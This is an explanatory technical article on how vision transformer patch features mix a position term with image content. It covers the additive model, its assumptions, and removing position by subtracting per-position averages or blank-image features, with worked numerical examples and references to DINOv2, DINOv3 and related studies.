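# Separating position from image content in vision transformer features

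## Patch features and the trace of position in them

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into a grid of small square patches and computes a vector for each one, called a patch feature, that describes what the image shows there. Researchers take patch features from large pre-trained models, often without further training, and use them to outline objects, estimate depth or find the same point in two pictures. But the features also depend on where in the grid a patch lies, and part of that dependence recurs across images regardless of what they show. Several groups have therefore proposed ways to split a patch feature into a position term, which comes from the patch's place in the grid, and a content term, which comes from the image. These methods range in complexity from subtracting an average to training a second network.

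### How the model computes a patch feature

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Their model splits an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers $x_i$ and multiplies it by a learned matrix $E$ to get a vector of length $D$. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence to summarize the whole image. The base-size version of DINOv2, a model that appears often in work on this subject, turns an image of 518 × 518 pixels into a grid of 37 × 37 patches and represents each patch with a vector of 768 numbers.

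At this point the vectors carry no information about where the patches lie. Attention, the operation that follows, treats its inputs as an unordered set: shuffle the patches, and the same outputs come back in shuffled order. The original design therefore adds a learned vector $e_i$, the position embedding, to each patch at the input:

$$z_0^i = x_i E + e_i$$

A stack of $L$ blocks then updates all the vectors together:

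$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which brings each vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. MSA is multi-head self-attention, which computes a query, a key and a value for every patch. The inner product of patch $i$'s query with patch $j$'s key determines how much of patch $j$'s value goes into the update of patch $i$. Several "heads" do this in parallel. MLP is a small two-layer network applied to each patch separately. After the last block the model normalises once more, $y = \mathrm{LN}(z_L)$, and the entry $y^i$ is the patch feature.

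Each block adds its update to the vector it received, so the whole computation unrolls into a sum:

$$z_L^i = x_i E + e_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\text{attention and MLP updates of patch } i)$$

The position embedding is therefore one of the terms summed to form the vector that enters the final normalisation, and it is the same for every image. The updates depend on it and can shrink, cancel or amplify it, so the trace of position at the output cannot be predicted from the algebra alone, although the algebra does show that the architecture has no built-in step for removing position.

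The position embeddings start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout and acquire it in training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that patches close together end up with similar position embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. If an image has a different number of patches than the training images, users interpolate the grid of embeddings to fit.

### Added and rotary encodings

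Many widely used models follow this additive scheme. DINOv2, CLIP and DeiT-III all add a learned position embedding at the input. DINOv2 is a general-purpose image model from Meta that learned from a large curated collection of pictures without labels. CLIP learned by matching images to text. DeiT-III is a recipe for training image classifiers on labelled ImageNet pictures.

Rotary embedding (RoPE) adds nothing to the patch vector. It acts inside attention, where it takes the numbers of each query and key two at a time and rotates each pair through an angle proportional to the patch's position. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$,

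$$(R_{m\theta}\, q)^\top (R_{n\theta}\, k) = q^\top R_{(n-m)\theta}\, k$$

so the attention score depends on position only through the offset $n-m$. The angle $\theta$ differs from pair to pair, which gives a range of fast and slow rotations. In the axial version for images, some pairs turn with the row and others with the column.

DINOv3 uses this scheme. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled up DINOv2's label-free training to a model of seven billion parameters, distilled it into smaller models, and added a regularisation step meant to avoid positional artefacts. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), the patches sit in a coordinate box from −1 to 1, and training randomly rescales the box by a factor between 0.5 and 2. EVA-02, the other rotary model in this literature, learned to reproduce the patch features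 of a CLIP model from partly masked images.

A rotary attention layer can express absolute position, even though no position vector enters the sum above. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What DINO Saw* by training a single attention layer to turn a fixed 32 × 32 grid of random values into the coordinates of each cell, and repeating the training with different encodings. The layer succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings. It failed with no encoding at all, which makes it unlikely that the successful layers had simply memorised the random input. It also failed with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two patches. Pawlowsky and colleagues suspect that the slowest rotations let a rotary layer represent long-range position. This small experiment shows only that a rotary layer can express absolute position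 when the training target requires it. Measurements of DINOv3, a full-scale rotary model, show that it does carry a great deal of information about absolute position.

### A pattern that stays in place

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) linked position embeddings to a recurring pattern in the output in *Denoising Vision Transformers*. They coloured each patch according to the main directions of variation among the features and saw grid-like artefacts that matched nothing in the picture. Three comparisons led them to attribute these artefacts to position.

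When DINOv2 was fed a tensor of zeros instead of an image, so that patches differed only in their position embeddings, its output was dominated by much the same pattern that appears with ordinary images. The feature maps of a DINOv2 trained without position embeddings had no such pattern. When successive frames of a video were run through a model, the artefacts stayed in roughly the same place in the frame, although the content changed considerably.

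These comparisons support one another. The zero input shows that position alone is enough to produce the pattern, though a blank tensor is unlike the training images and might provoke unusual behaviour. The video frames remove most of that doubt, because the pattern also stays fixed when the content is real. Removing the position embeddings removes the pattern, which is evidence that they cause it, at least in DINOv2. All of this evidence is visual, however, and Yang and colleagues wrote that the underlying reason for the artefacts remained unclear.

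The pattern also changes with depth. In the small, base and large versions of DINOv2, it is smooth and slowly varying in the shallow layers and finer in the deep ones. The trace of position in the output is therefore a transformed version of the position embedding, not a copy of it.

These first findings cover models from 2021 to 2023. Yang and colleagues reported artefacts in every model they examined, but the strength of the artefacts varied widely. They saw few in the original DINO of 2021 or in MAE, a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. EVA-02 had them despite its rotary encoding, but it is a poor test of that encoding because it learned from CLIP features that already contained artefacts, and its pattern in the later layers resembles CLIP's.

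Later measurements complicate the claim that the problem is universal. Pawlowsky and colleagues could recover little positional information from CLIP, EVA-02 or supervised classifiers, but a good deal from the original DINO. Differences in method partly explain the disagreement. Their test measures how well a linear model can extract smooth coordinates, so a fine-grained pattern fixed in place could score low even if it is easy to see, while a gentle gradient across the image may score high but be hard to notice in a coloured map.

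### Where the pattern does harm

Any method that compares features across images can match patches that share a position but not content. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found this problem in DINOv3 while working on in-context segmentation, the task of finding in a new image whatever a user has outlined in a reference image. They averaged the features inside the outline into a single vector and computed its inner product with every patch feature of the new image. The right object matched well, but patches at the same coordinates as the reference region also scored high, whatever they showed, so the left side of one picture tended to match the left side of another. The same happened when the reference was a single marked point.

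The false matches appeared mostly in empty areas such as uniform background, which suggests that position dominates the features where there is little content. Cuttano and colleagues found the effect much weaker in DINOv2. They suspect Gram anchoring, a part of DINOv3's training that stabilises the similarities between patches, and mention the change in position encoding as another possible contributor. They tested neither explanation. *DINO-KNN* (2026), a segmentation method based on nearest-neighbour search, applies their remedy before any matching.

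Position also distorts feature comparisons within a single image when the image has little or no layout. A micrograph of a metal alloy is a texture, so a grain in the top right corner is the same kind of thing as one in the bottom left and should have similar features. Pawlowsky and colleagues ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups by closeness, on DINOv2 features of such a micrograph. The groups followed location rather than microstructure. The researchers chose their examples to show this effect, and the same procedure gave sensible groups on ordinary photographs.

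A classifier trained on a few hand-labelled pixels and then used to label the rest of the image failed in a related way. With DINOv2 features from images of battery electrodes, it missed whole classes in the centre or at the bottom. Such errors would distort any estimate of how porous the material is. The labels were deliberately very sparse and widely spread to make the task hard, and adding more labels closer together can improve the result.

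*AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes a system that operates an electron microscope, shows the same bias in DINOv3. It averages the similarity between one chosen patch and all others over 45 micrographs, so that the content of individual images largely cancels out. Patches near the edge still resemble a chosen edge patch, and patches near the centre resemble a chosen central one, more strongly in later layers. Direct neighbours would be somewhat similar even without this bias, because they often show parts of the same structure.

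### High-norm tokens are a different artefact

Vision transformers have another well-known flaw, which produces odd spots in feature maps and is easy to confuse with the trace of position. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2% of DINOv2's patch features have a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the rest. These features occur where a patch looks almost the same as its neighbours, typically in plain background, so their location depends on the image. In the DINOv2 family, they appeared only in the large, huge and giant versions, and only after about a third of the training.

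Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes (linear models on top of the frozen features) to find out what these outliers contain. The probes predicted a patch's exact position correctly 22.8% of the time from outliers and 41.7% from normal patches. When classifying aircraft types from a single patch feature, they reached 79.1% accuracy on outliers and 17.1% on normal patches. The researchers think the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image and discards the local information there, including position.

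The remedy is to give the model somewhere else to store that information. Darcet and colleagues added a few learned vectors, called registers, to the input sequence and discarded them at the output. Models trained this way had no outliers among their patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later traced the outliers to a sparse set of neurons and added registers to already trained models at test time, with comparable performance.

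Registers do not remove the positional pattern. Darcet and colleagues found that a probe predicted the exact position of normal patches with 66.3% accuracy in a model without registers and 65.8% in a model with four registers. Yang and colleagues still saw weak artefacts in DINOv2 with registers. They also saw them in small and base models, where there are no extreme norms to identify them.

The two flaws overlap in some ways. Darcet and colleagues found outliers more often near the border of the grid, which they attributed to photographers placing the subject in the middle. In the original DINOv2, the outliers also formed vertical stripes. Darcet and colleagues traced these to interpolating position embeddings from a 16 × 16 grid to a 7 × 7 one without smoothing during training, and the stripes disappeared once they corrected this. A map of outlier frequency over many images can therefore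 look positional even though each outlier depends on what its image shows.

Which tokens count as outliers also depends on the detection method. Darcet and colleagues set a norm threshold of 150 by hand after seeing two separate groups in the distribution of norms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. That rule makes models easier to compare, but it flags 2% of tokens even in a model with no separate high-norm group.

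### Measures of quality and of position

Studies of these methods mostly report one of three numbers.

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well a predicted segmentation matches the annotation. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both assign to the class by the number that at least one assigns to it, then averages these ratios over the classes. A perfect score is 1, or 100%.

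The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK@T) measures how accurately a method matches points between images. Given a marked point in one image, such as the tip of a bird's beak, the method predicts the corresponding point in another. The prediction counts as correct if it lies within a normalised distance T of the true point, so a smaller T is stricter.

R² scores how well a regression predicts a quantity, here the coordinates of a patch from its feature:

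$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \hat{p}_i)^2}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the true coordinate, $\hat{p}_i$ the predicted one and $\bar{p}$ the average. A value of 1 means that the probe recovers position exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average every time. Pawlowsky and colleagues fit their probe on about 2.5% of the patches in an image and compute R² on the others. Scored in this way R² can fall below zero, because a relation that the probe picked up from a few patches may fail on the rest and give predictions worse than the average.

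## The additive model and its assumptions

To identify what to remove from a patch feature, a method needs a model of how position and content combine, which an R² score does not provide. Almost every method for this task starts from the simplest such model, which treats the feature as the sum of the two.

### The equation

Write $y^i(x)$ for the feature of patch $i$ in image $x$. The additive model splits it into four vectors:

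$$y^i(x) = \mu + g^i + f^i(x) + h^i(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean feature over all patches and images, $g^i$ is the position term, and $f^i(x)$ is the content term. If the same content moves to another position, its content term should move with it unchanged. The interaction term $h^i(x)$ contains whatever depends on position and content jointly.

Yang and colleagues write the same idea for a whole feature map:

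$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{pos}) + h(x, E_{pos})$$

where $E_{pos}$ is the set of position embeddings. This version has no separate mean, so the mean has to sit inside $f$ or $g$. Yang and colleagues note that if a model had no position embeddings and treated every place alike, $g$ and $h$ would add up to a constant that could merge into $f$. Their notation also ties the position term to an embedding vector, which a rotary model does not have. Making $g^i$ a function of the patch's place covers both kinds of model.

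By itself the equation cannot be wrong, because $h$ can absorb any misfit. It becomes useful only when further assumptions restrict the terms.

### Four assumptions

Additivity means the interaction between position and content is small enough to ignore. Moving a patch's content from the left edge to the right edge then changes its feature by the same vector, whether the patch shows a face or blank sky. Additivity fails if the model encodes position strongly in sky patches but weakly in face patches.

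Attention gives position and content a way to mix. Suppose two patches have vectors $g+f$ and $g'+f'$ inside the network, and let $W$ be the matrix that combines the query and key weights. The attention score between them is proportional to

$$(g+f)^\top W (g'+f') = g^\top W g' + g^\top W f' + f^\top W g' + f^\top W f'$$

The two middle products pair the position of one patch with the content of the other. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares the sizes of such products in DINOv2 and in a supervised vision transformer. Products that involve content dominate in both models, and the mixed ones are larger in DINOv2 at every layer. These are scores inside attention, so they show that the model combines position and content, but not how much of their interaction reaches the output.

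Input invariance means that the position term is the same vector for every image. Even groups that rely on this assumption describe it as approximate. Yang and colleagues write that the artefacts persist "with minor variation across different images". *EmerNeRF* (2023), which reconstructs driving scenes from camera images and attaches DINOv2 features to them, reports that the patterns appear "(almost) consistently across all images".

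The assumption would fail if, for example, the position gradient were steeper in a micrograph than in a holiday photograph. Pawlowsky and colleagues may have found such a difference. Their probe recovered coordinates from the small DINOv2 with an R² of 0.86 on micrographs and 0.89 on white noise, but 0.70 on photographs of everyday textures. They suggest that position is either stronger in images unlike the training data or less mixed with real content there. Only the first explanation would violate input invariance, because even a fixed position term is easier to recover when the content around it varies less.

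The content term is assumed to be equivariant. If $t$ is a crop, a shift or a flip, then $f(t(x)) = t(f(x))$, so transforming the image and then computing its content features gives the same result as computing the features first and then transforming them. A tight crop can break this assumption. A patch that shows part of a wheel gets some of its meaning from the car around it. If the crop removes the car, attention can no longer use that context, and the patch's feature changes even though its pixels stay the same. Flips can also break the assumption where handedness matters, as when a letter b turns into a d.

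Resizing an image can also break equivariance, even when the features contain less positional information. Pawlowsky and colleagues fine-tuned a DINOv2 to use ALiBi instead of its position embeddings, then enlarged a picture of a dog from 518 to 1246 pixels on a side. Patches on the dog's head kept similar features in the original DINOv2, but in the fine-tuned model, which carries much less positional information, the features shifted towards local colour and texture.

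The remaining assumption is that content is independent of position across the images a method averages. Ordinary photographs violate this assumption because the sky is usually at the top. The average over the top row of many photographs therefore contains some sky, and subtracting it removes information about sky along with the position term. Pawlowsky and colleagues ran their main probe on micrographs because photographs can contain real gradients, such as a sunset or a receding field of view, that could be mistaken for positional bias.

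An artificial dataset can make the assumption true by design. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) studied vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. They built 1,000 scenes of 6 to 12 simple coloured shapes, placed at random in three-dimensional space. They also model an object's vector as a sum of a part for the object's identity, a part for its location in the scene, and a remainder for interactions and noise. When they average the vectors of, say, the red cube over many scenes, the random locations cancel out and the identity part remains. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of scenes.

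Even if position and content are independent in the data, the model may not represent them separately. In a test on 50 scenes, Wang and Gao shuffled the objects' colours without changing their positions. The model's answers about which object was nearer changed in 41.0% of cases, almost as often as when they scrambled the positions (48.6%). The test measured answers rather than feature vectors, so the model may form a separable representation and mix position and content only afterwards.

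Not every method needs all four assumptions. The independence assumption matters when a method averages over ordinary photographs, but much less when it compares views of a single image, because the same content then appears at many positions.

### Why the final normalisation breaks additivity

The network's last step, layer normalisation, would not be additive even if everything before it were exactly additive. It works on each vector separately, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) points out, so each patch gets its own scale.

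*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) gives a geometric account of the operation. Subtracting the mean amounts to a projection $\Pi$ onto the plane perpendicular to $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, and standardising the spread amounts to rescaling the result to a fixed length. Write $\gamma$ for the learned stretch of each coordinate and $\beta$ for the learned shift. If the vector that enters is exactly $\mu + g^i + f^i(x)$, the output is

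$$y^i(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{\Pi\mu + \Pi g^i + \Pi f^i(x)}{\sigma^i(x)} + \beta, \qquad \sigma^i(x) = \frac{\lVert \Pi(\mu + g^i + f^i(x)) \rVert}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $D$ is the length of the feature vector. The projection, the stretch and the shift all respect the sum. The division does not, because $\sigma^i(x)$ depends on the content. The position term enters the output as $\gamma \odot \Pi g^i / \sigma^i(x)$, a vector with a fixed direction whose length changes from image to image.

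Suppose that the position part of a vector has length 12 and the content part is at right angles to it, ignoring the overall mean and the learned stretch. In a plain patch with a content part of length 5, the whole vector has length 13, so after normalisation the position part is 0.92 of the standard length. In a busy patch with a content part of length 16, the whole vector has length 20, and the position part is 0.60 of the standard length. Subtracting the average, 0.76, removes too little position from the plain patch and too much from the busy one. A method that removes everything along the position direction would not have this problem.

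This may help explain why Cuttano and colleagues saw false matches mostly in uniform backgrounds. If plain patches have short content vectors, normalisation enlarges their position term.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that layer normalisation is a linear map plus a shift if one treats $\sigma$ as a constant. The additive model is therefore a good approximation when all patches have about the same $\sigma$, but a poor one when $\sigma$ varies widely. RMSNorm, a variant that many language models use, doesn't subtract the mean but still divides each vector by its own size, so it breaks additivity in the same way. Some methods add another division, such as *DINO-KNN*, which scales every feature to unit length before and after removing position.

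### A worked example

A small example illustrates the split. Two images each have a row of three patches, at positions −1, 0 and +1, and each patch's feature has two numbers.

| | Position −1 | Position 0 | Position +1 | Image mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Image B | (−4, 3) | (−1, 3) | (2, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Position mean | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |

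The overall mean is (0, 2). Subtracting it from the position means gives position effects of (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0). Subtracting it from the image means gives image effects of (1, −1) for A and (−1, 1) for B. For now, we treat the image effect as the effect of content, as if each image showed the same thing in all three patches.

The interaction is what remains of each feature after subtracting the overall mean, the position effect and the image effect. For image A at position −1 this is

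$$(0,1) - (0,2) - (-2,0) - (1,-1) = (1,0)$$

The same calculation gives (0, 0) and (−1, 0) for the other two patches of image A, and (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) for image B.

We can compare the parts by squaring the length of each vector and adding up over all six patches. Each position effect occurs in two images, which gives $2 \times (4 + 0 + 4) = 16$. Each image effect occurs at three positions, which gives $3 \times (2 + 2) = 12$. The interactions add 4. The total is 32, which is also the sum of the squared distances of the six features from the overall mean. Position accounts for 50% of the variation, image for 37.5% and interaction for 12.5%.

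### The same split in trained models

Statisticians know this calculation as a two-way analysis of variance. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied it to the internal vectors of language models, with position in the text in place of position in an image. For a token at place $t$ in text $c$, they write

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

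In their notation, $h$ is the whole vector, not the interaction. They estimated the terms by taking the same averages as in the example over several thousand texts.

The size of the position part varied widely between models. Its average size relative to the mean-subtracted vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 across the layers of GPT-2 on web text, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2. GPT-2 adds learned position embeddings at the input, while Llama 2 uses rotary encoding. The same pattern does not hold in vision, where DINOv3 uses rotary encoding and is among the most positional models.

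Song and Zhong also found that the position vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace (about 11 dimensions in GPT-2) and are nearly perpendicular to the context vectors. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was about 0.05 in GPT-2, where random vectors would give about 0.1. In Llama 2 it was between 0.19 and 0.32, so the two sets were less cleanly separated. Additivity does not require the two parts to be perpendicular, but removing a position direction leaves the content intact only if they are nearly perpendicular.

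The position vectors had a similar shape when Song and Zhong computed them from unfamiliar input, such as program code for GPT-2 or random tokens for BLOOM. This is some evidence for input invariance, but not proof, because two sets of vectors can trace similar curves and still differ.

The scheme's weak point is the residual, which Song and Zhong report is not negligible and contains information about the individual token. This is unsurprising, since the words in a text differ from one position to the next. They therefore often merge $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ and $\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$ into a single vector.

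*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition*, which builds on their work, does the same for vision transformers from the start. Its three terms are an overall mean, a position effect averaged over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and a "content residual" that contains everything else, including any interaction. As a check, linear probes trained to predict each patch's position from the residual did no better than chance at any layer.

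That check is weaker than it looks, because subtracting the average at each position makes the average residual zero at every position, which leaves a linear probe no way to tell positions apart. The probe's failure therefore follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. A nonlinear trace of position can survive. In the two-image example, the size of the first number still reveals the position after this subtraction. The probe also cannot detect whether the subtraction removed some image content along with the position effect, as it would if ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle.

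### What one view of each image cannot settle

The example assumed that each image had uniform content. Without it, the interaction is ambiguous because two explanations fit equally well when the first number of the feature rises by 1 per patch in image A and by 3 in image B.

One is a true interaction. Each image has the same content at every position, but the position term is half its average size in image A and one and a half times its average size in image B.

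The other is that the content of the images varies from patch to patch, with position adding (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0) in both images and no interaction. Relative to the overall mean, the content of image A is then (2, −1), (1, −1) and (0, −1), and that of image B is (−2, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1).

Both explanations reproduce all six features exactly, and more images would not help distinguish them. Each patch of each image appears only once, at one position, so a new image adds three features but also three unknown pieces of content.

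A second view of the same image can decide. Slide image A one patch to the left, so that the patch with feature (1, 1) moves from position 0 to position −1. If the content is uniform, the patch should take on the feature that image A had at that position before, (0, 1). If the content varies, the patch takes its own content with it, and its new feature should be

$$(0,2) + (-2,0) + (1,-1) = (-1,1)$$

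Because the two predictions differ, a single measurement can distinguish them, but only if equivariance holds. If the shift changes the content term by altering the patch's surroundings, the measured interaction will include that change.

Even unlimited views leave one thing open. For any constant vector $k$,

$$(g^i + k) + (f^i(x) - k) = g^i + f^i(x)$$

so a constant can move freely between the position term and the content term without changing any feature. Only a convention can fix it. Song and Zhong require the position effects to average to zero and keep the overall mean separate.

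The choice of constant affects later steps that use cosine similarity. Adding the same vector to every patch leaves the distances between patches unchanged but changes their cosine similarities, which depend on direction from the origin. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, and adding (1, 1) to both raises it to 0.8. Two methods that differ only in the constant can therefore rank matches differently.

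A linear gradient across the grid can also be ambiguous if the views differ only by shifts and each view can have its own constant. Adding a gradient to the content and subtracting it from the position term then changes each view by at most a constant, which the view's own constant can absorb. Flipped or resized views remove this ambiguity because they reverse or stretch the content but not the grid.

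### How widely the position term stays fixed

Methods differ in the range of images across which they treat the position component as constant. A wider range requires a stronger assumption that this component does not depend on the input image.

Cuttano and colleagues estimate the position subspace, a small set of directions, from a single image of random noise and remove it from every image they process. *DINO-KNN* uses the same directions for all images and datasets. *Lens* (2026), a search system for satellite imagery, estimates its directions from an image of constant colour and applies them to every tile in an archive. *Lens* justifies this by the fact that a constant image does not depend on any particular tile, but position could still take different forms in different tiles.

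These methods assume only that the directions of the position term stay the same, so they can tolerate changes in its size. Cuttano and colleagues support this assumption with maps of features from noise and flat textures, which show a stable, low-dimensional pattern. But these inputs contain almost no content, so the maps cannot show whether the same directions carry position in a crowded street scene.

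*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* subtracts a dataset average, which requires the position vectors to be constant across the dataset. *EmerNeRF* requires them to be constant only across the images of the scene it reconstructs. It learns a single map of position vectors for all these images and assumes that the map can be subtracted from each image's features.

Yang and colleagues share the position map over the narrowest range, fitting a separate map for each image and sharing it only among crops and flips of that image. Their fit can therefore handle a position term that varies between images. But it leaves a free constant for each image, because the part of their loss that fits the position and content maps depends only on their sum. They report that features cleaned one image at a time differ in distribution, which makes them harder to compare across images. They attribute this to sample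 bias, but a constant divided differently between the two maps in each image would have the same effect.

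## Subtracting the average feature at each position

If the position term is the same vector for every image, averaging the features at each position over many images should reveal it, because the content varies between images and largely cancels out. Subtracting this average from the features of a new image requires no training and no change to the model.

### The procedure

1. Bring $n$ images to one resolution, run them through the frozen model, and keep the patch features from the layer that the later task will use.
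2. Average the features at each grid position: $m^i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} y^i(x_k)$.
3. Average the resulting map over all $N$ positions to get the overall mean: $\bar m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m^i$.
4. For each new image, subtract the map and, if wanted, add back the overall mean: $\tilde y^i(x) = y^i(x) - m^i + \bar m$.

Adding back $\bar m$ gives the cleaned features the same mean as the raw ones, which matters for cosine similarities and for any classifier trained on raw features.

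For the base-size DINOv2 at 518 × 518 pixels, the map has 37 × 37 × 768 entries, or about a million numbers. It occupies about four megabytes, and applying it takes one subtraction per number.

Under the additive model, the average at position $i$ is approximately

$$m^i \approx \mu + g^i + \overline{f^i} + \overline{h^i}$$

where the bars denote averages over the images. The subtraction therefore removes the position term $g^i$, but also the average content at that position and the average interaction. It isolates position only if the last two terms are the same everywhere in the grid.

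Each layer needs its own map, because the size of the position term varies with depth. Song and Zhong found that in GPT-2 on web text, the position term had a relative size of 0.97 after the eighth layer but only 0.08 after the twelfth and last. In the DINOv3 maps of *AutoRASOR*, the position term instead grows with depth.

Changing the resolution changes the grid, so users must either compute a new map or interpolate the old one. Interpolation works if the position term varies smoothly across the image. It would blur the fine-grained pattern in the deep layers of DINOv2, and a coarser grid can't represent a pattern that alternates from one patch to the next. Running the $n$ images again at the new resolution is safer and usually practical.

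### How many images it takes

Let $V_i$ be the mean squared distance between the features at position $i$ and their true average. If the images are independent, the deviations of different images are uncorrelated, so the cross terms vanish when we square the error of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m^i - \mathbb{E}[y^i]\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} V_i = \frac{V_i}{n}$$

The typical error is the square root of this, $\sqrt{V_i/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many images.

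Suppose the position term has length 10 and the features at one position typically lie 30 away from their average. Estimating that average from a single image gives an error of 30, three times the length of the position term. Using a hundred images reduces the error to 3, and using ten thousand reduces it to 0.3. The 5,000 photographs in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* reduce the error to about 1/71 of the features' typical distance from their average, and the 6,400 text sequences that Song and Zhong used reduce it to 1/80.

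The formula assumes that the images are independent. A thousand consecutive frames from one car camera show much the same street, so their average feature at each position will still contain much of that street's content.

This method subtracts the same average map from every image, so any remaining error in the map at position $i$ adds the same wrong vector to patch $i$ each time. The error acts as a new, weaker position term and does not average out later.

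High-norm tokens can also distort the average. If 2% of the features at a position are ten times the normal length and all point in the same direction, they add a vector of 0.2 times the normal length to the average. Because these tokens are more common near the border of the grid, the map would show a border effect that most images don't have. Excluding them, or taking the median of each coordinate, reduces the problem. Song and Zhong similarly excluded the first token of each text sequence, which attracts a large share of the attention.

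### Using a blank image instead

A cheaper option is to run one blank image $x_0$ through the model and take its output, minus its own mean, as the position term:

$$\hat g^i = y^i(x_0) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y^j(x_0)$$

The position term can also be estimated from a single blank image. Every patch shows the same thing, so the content term should be constant across patches, and subtracting the mean over patches removes it. This method needs no photographs, and a new resolution requires only one more forward pass. But it assumes that the position term is the same for a blank image as for a street scene, even though a blank image is unlike anything in the training data.

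Yang and colleagues provide some support for this assumption. The position patterns they fitted to real images closely resemble DINOv2's output at various depths when its input is a tensor of zeros. But their coloured maps show only the shape of a pattern, not its absolute size, which subtraction depends on.

Results from language models suggest that the shape of the position part is more stable across inputs than its size. In Song and Zhong's measurements, the position vectors of BLOOM spanned about 10 dimensions on both web text and random tokens. In GPT-2, however, the relative size of the position part after the eighth layer was 0.97 on web text and 0.49 on program code. This measure compares position with the total variation of the features, so the lower value on code could mean either that the position part is smaller or that everything else varies more.

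The final layer normalisation gives a reason to expect the position part of a blank patch to differ in size from that of a patch with content. In the earlier example, the position part was 0.92 of the standard length in a plain patch and 0.60 in a busy one. In a blank patch with no content vector, it would be 1.00. Subtracting the blank patch's position part leaves −0.08 in the plain patch and −0.40 in the busy one, so two thirds of the busy patch's position part remains, with its sign reversed. Subtracting the average over the two kinds of patch, 0.76, leaves 0.16 in the plain patch and −0.16 in the busy one.

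Blank images may also trigger high-norm tokens, because every patch looks the same as its neighbours. If a large model without registers produces such tokens at a few places in the grid, subtracting the blank-image features adds a spike at those places in every image.

Random noise avoids uniform patches, but each patch shows different noise, so a single noise image has the error of an average with $n = 1$. Reducing that error takes many noise images. Cuttano and colleagues use a single noise image only to find directions, which they estimate from all its patches together.

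Users can quickly test the blank-image assumption by running a black, a grey and a white image through the model. The three maps should be identical after centring, and any difference between them shows how much the estimate depends on the input. Identical maps would not prove that the estimate fits real photographs.

### What remains in the two-image example

Subtracting the position means from the two images of the worked example gives:

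| | Position −1 | Position 0 | Position +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Image B | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Position mean | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The method subtracts the average slope of 2 per patch from the first number. This changes image A's slope from 1 to −1 and image B's from 3 to +1.

The result is correct if these remaining slopes are content, but if they come from an interaction, the method has removed too much position from A and too little from B.

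Subtracting the average feature at each position reduces the squared variation from 32 to 16. It removes all the variation that the earlier analysis assigned to position and leaves the image effects (12) and the interaction (4) unchanged.

### Equal means defeat every linear predictor

All three position means in the table are now equal. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a chosen concept from a model's internal vectors, proves that if the average vector is the same for every class, no linear predictor can do better than one that ignores the vector. Here the classes are the grid positions, so the features do not help a linear probe predict position.

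The proof is short. Take any linear predictor $\eta(y) = Ay + b$ and any loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or cross-entropy. Convexity means that the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average loss. For the patches at position $i$, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(y), i)\,\big|\, i\big] \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}\big(A\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid i] + b,\; i\big) = \mathcal{L}(A\bar m + b,\; i)$$

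The last step holds because every position has the same mean $\bar m$. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always outputs $A\bar m + b$. This constant predictor does at least as well as $\eta$ at every position, so $\eta$ cannot outperform the best constant predictor.

The same holds for a least-squares probe that predicts row and column coordinates. When the mean feature is the same at every position, the covariance between features and coordinates is zero, so the best linear fit is constant.

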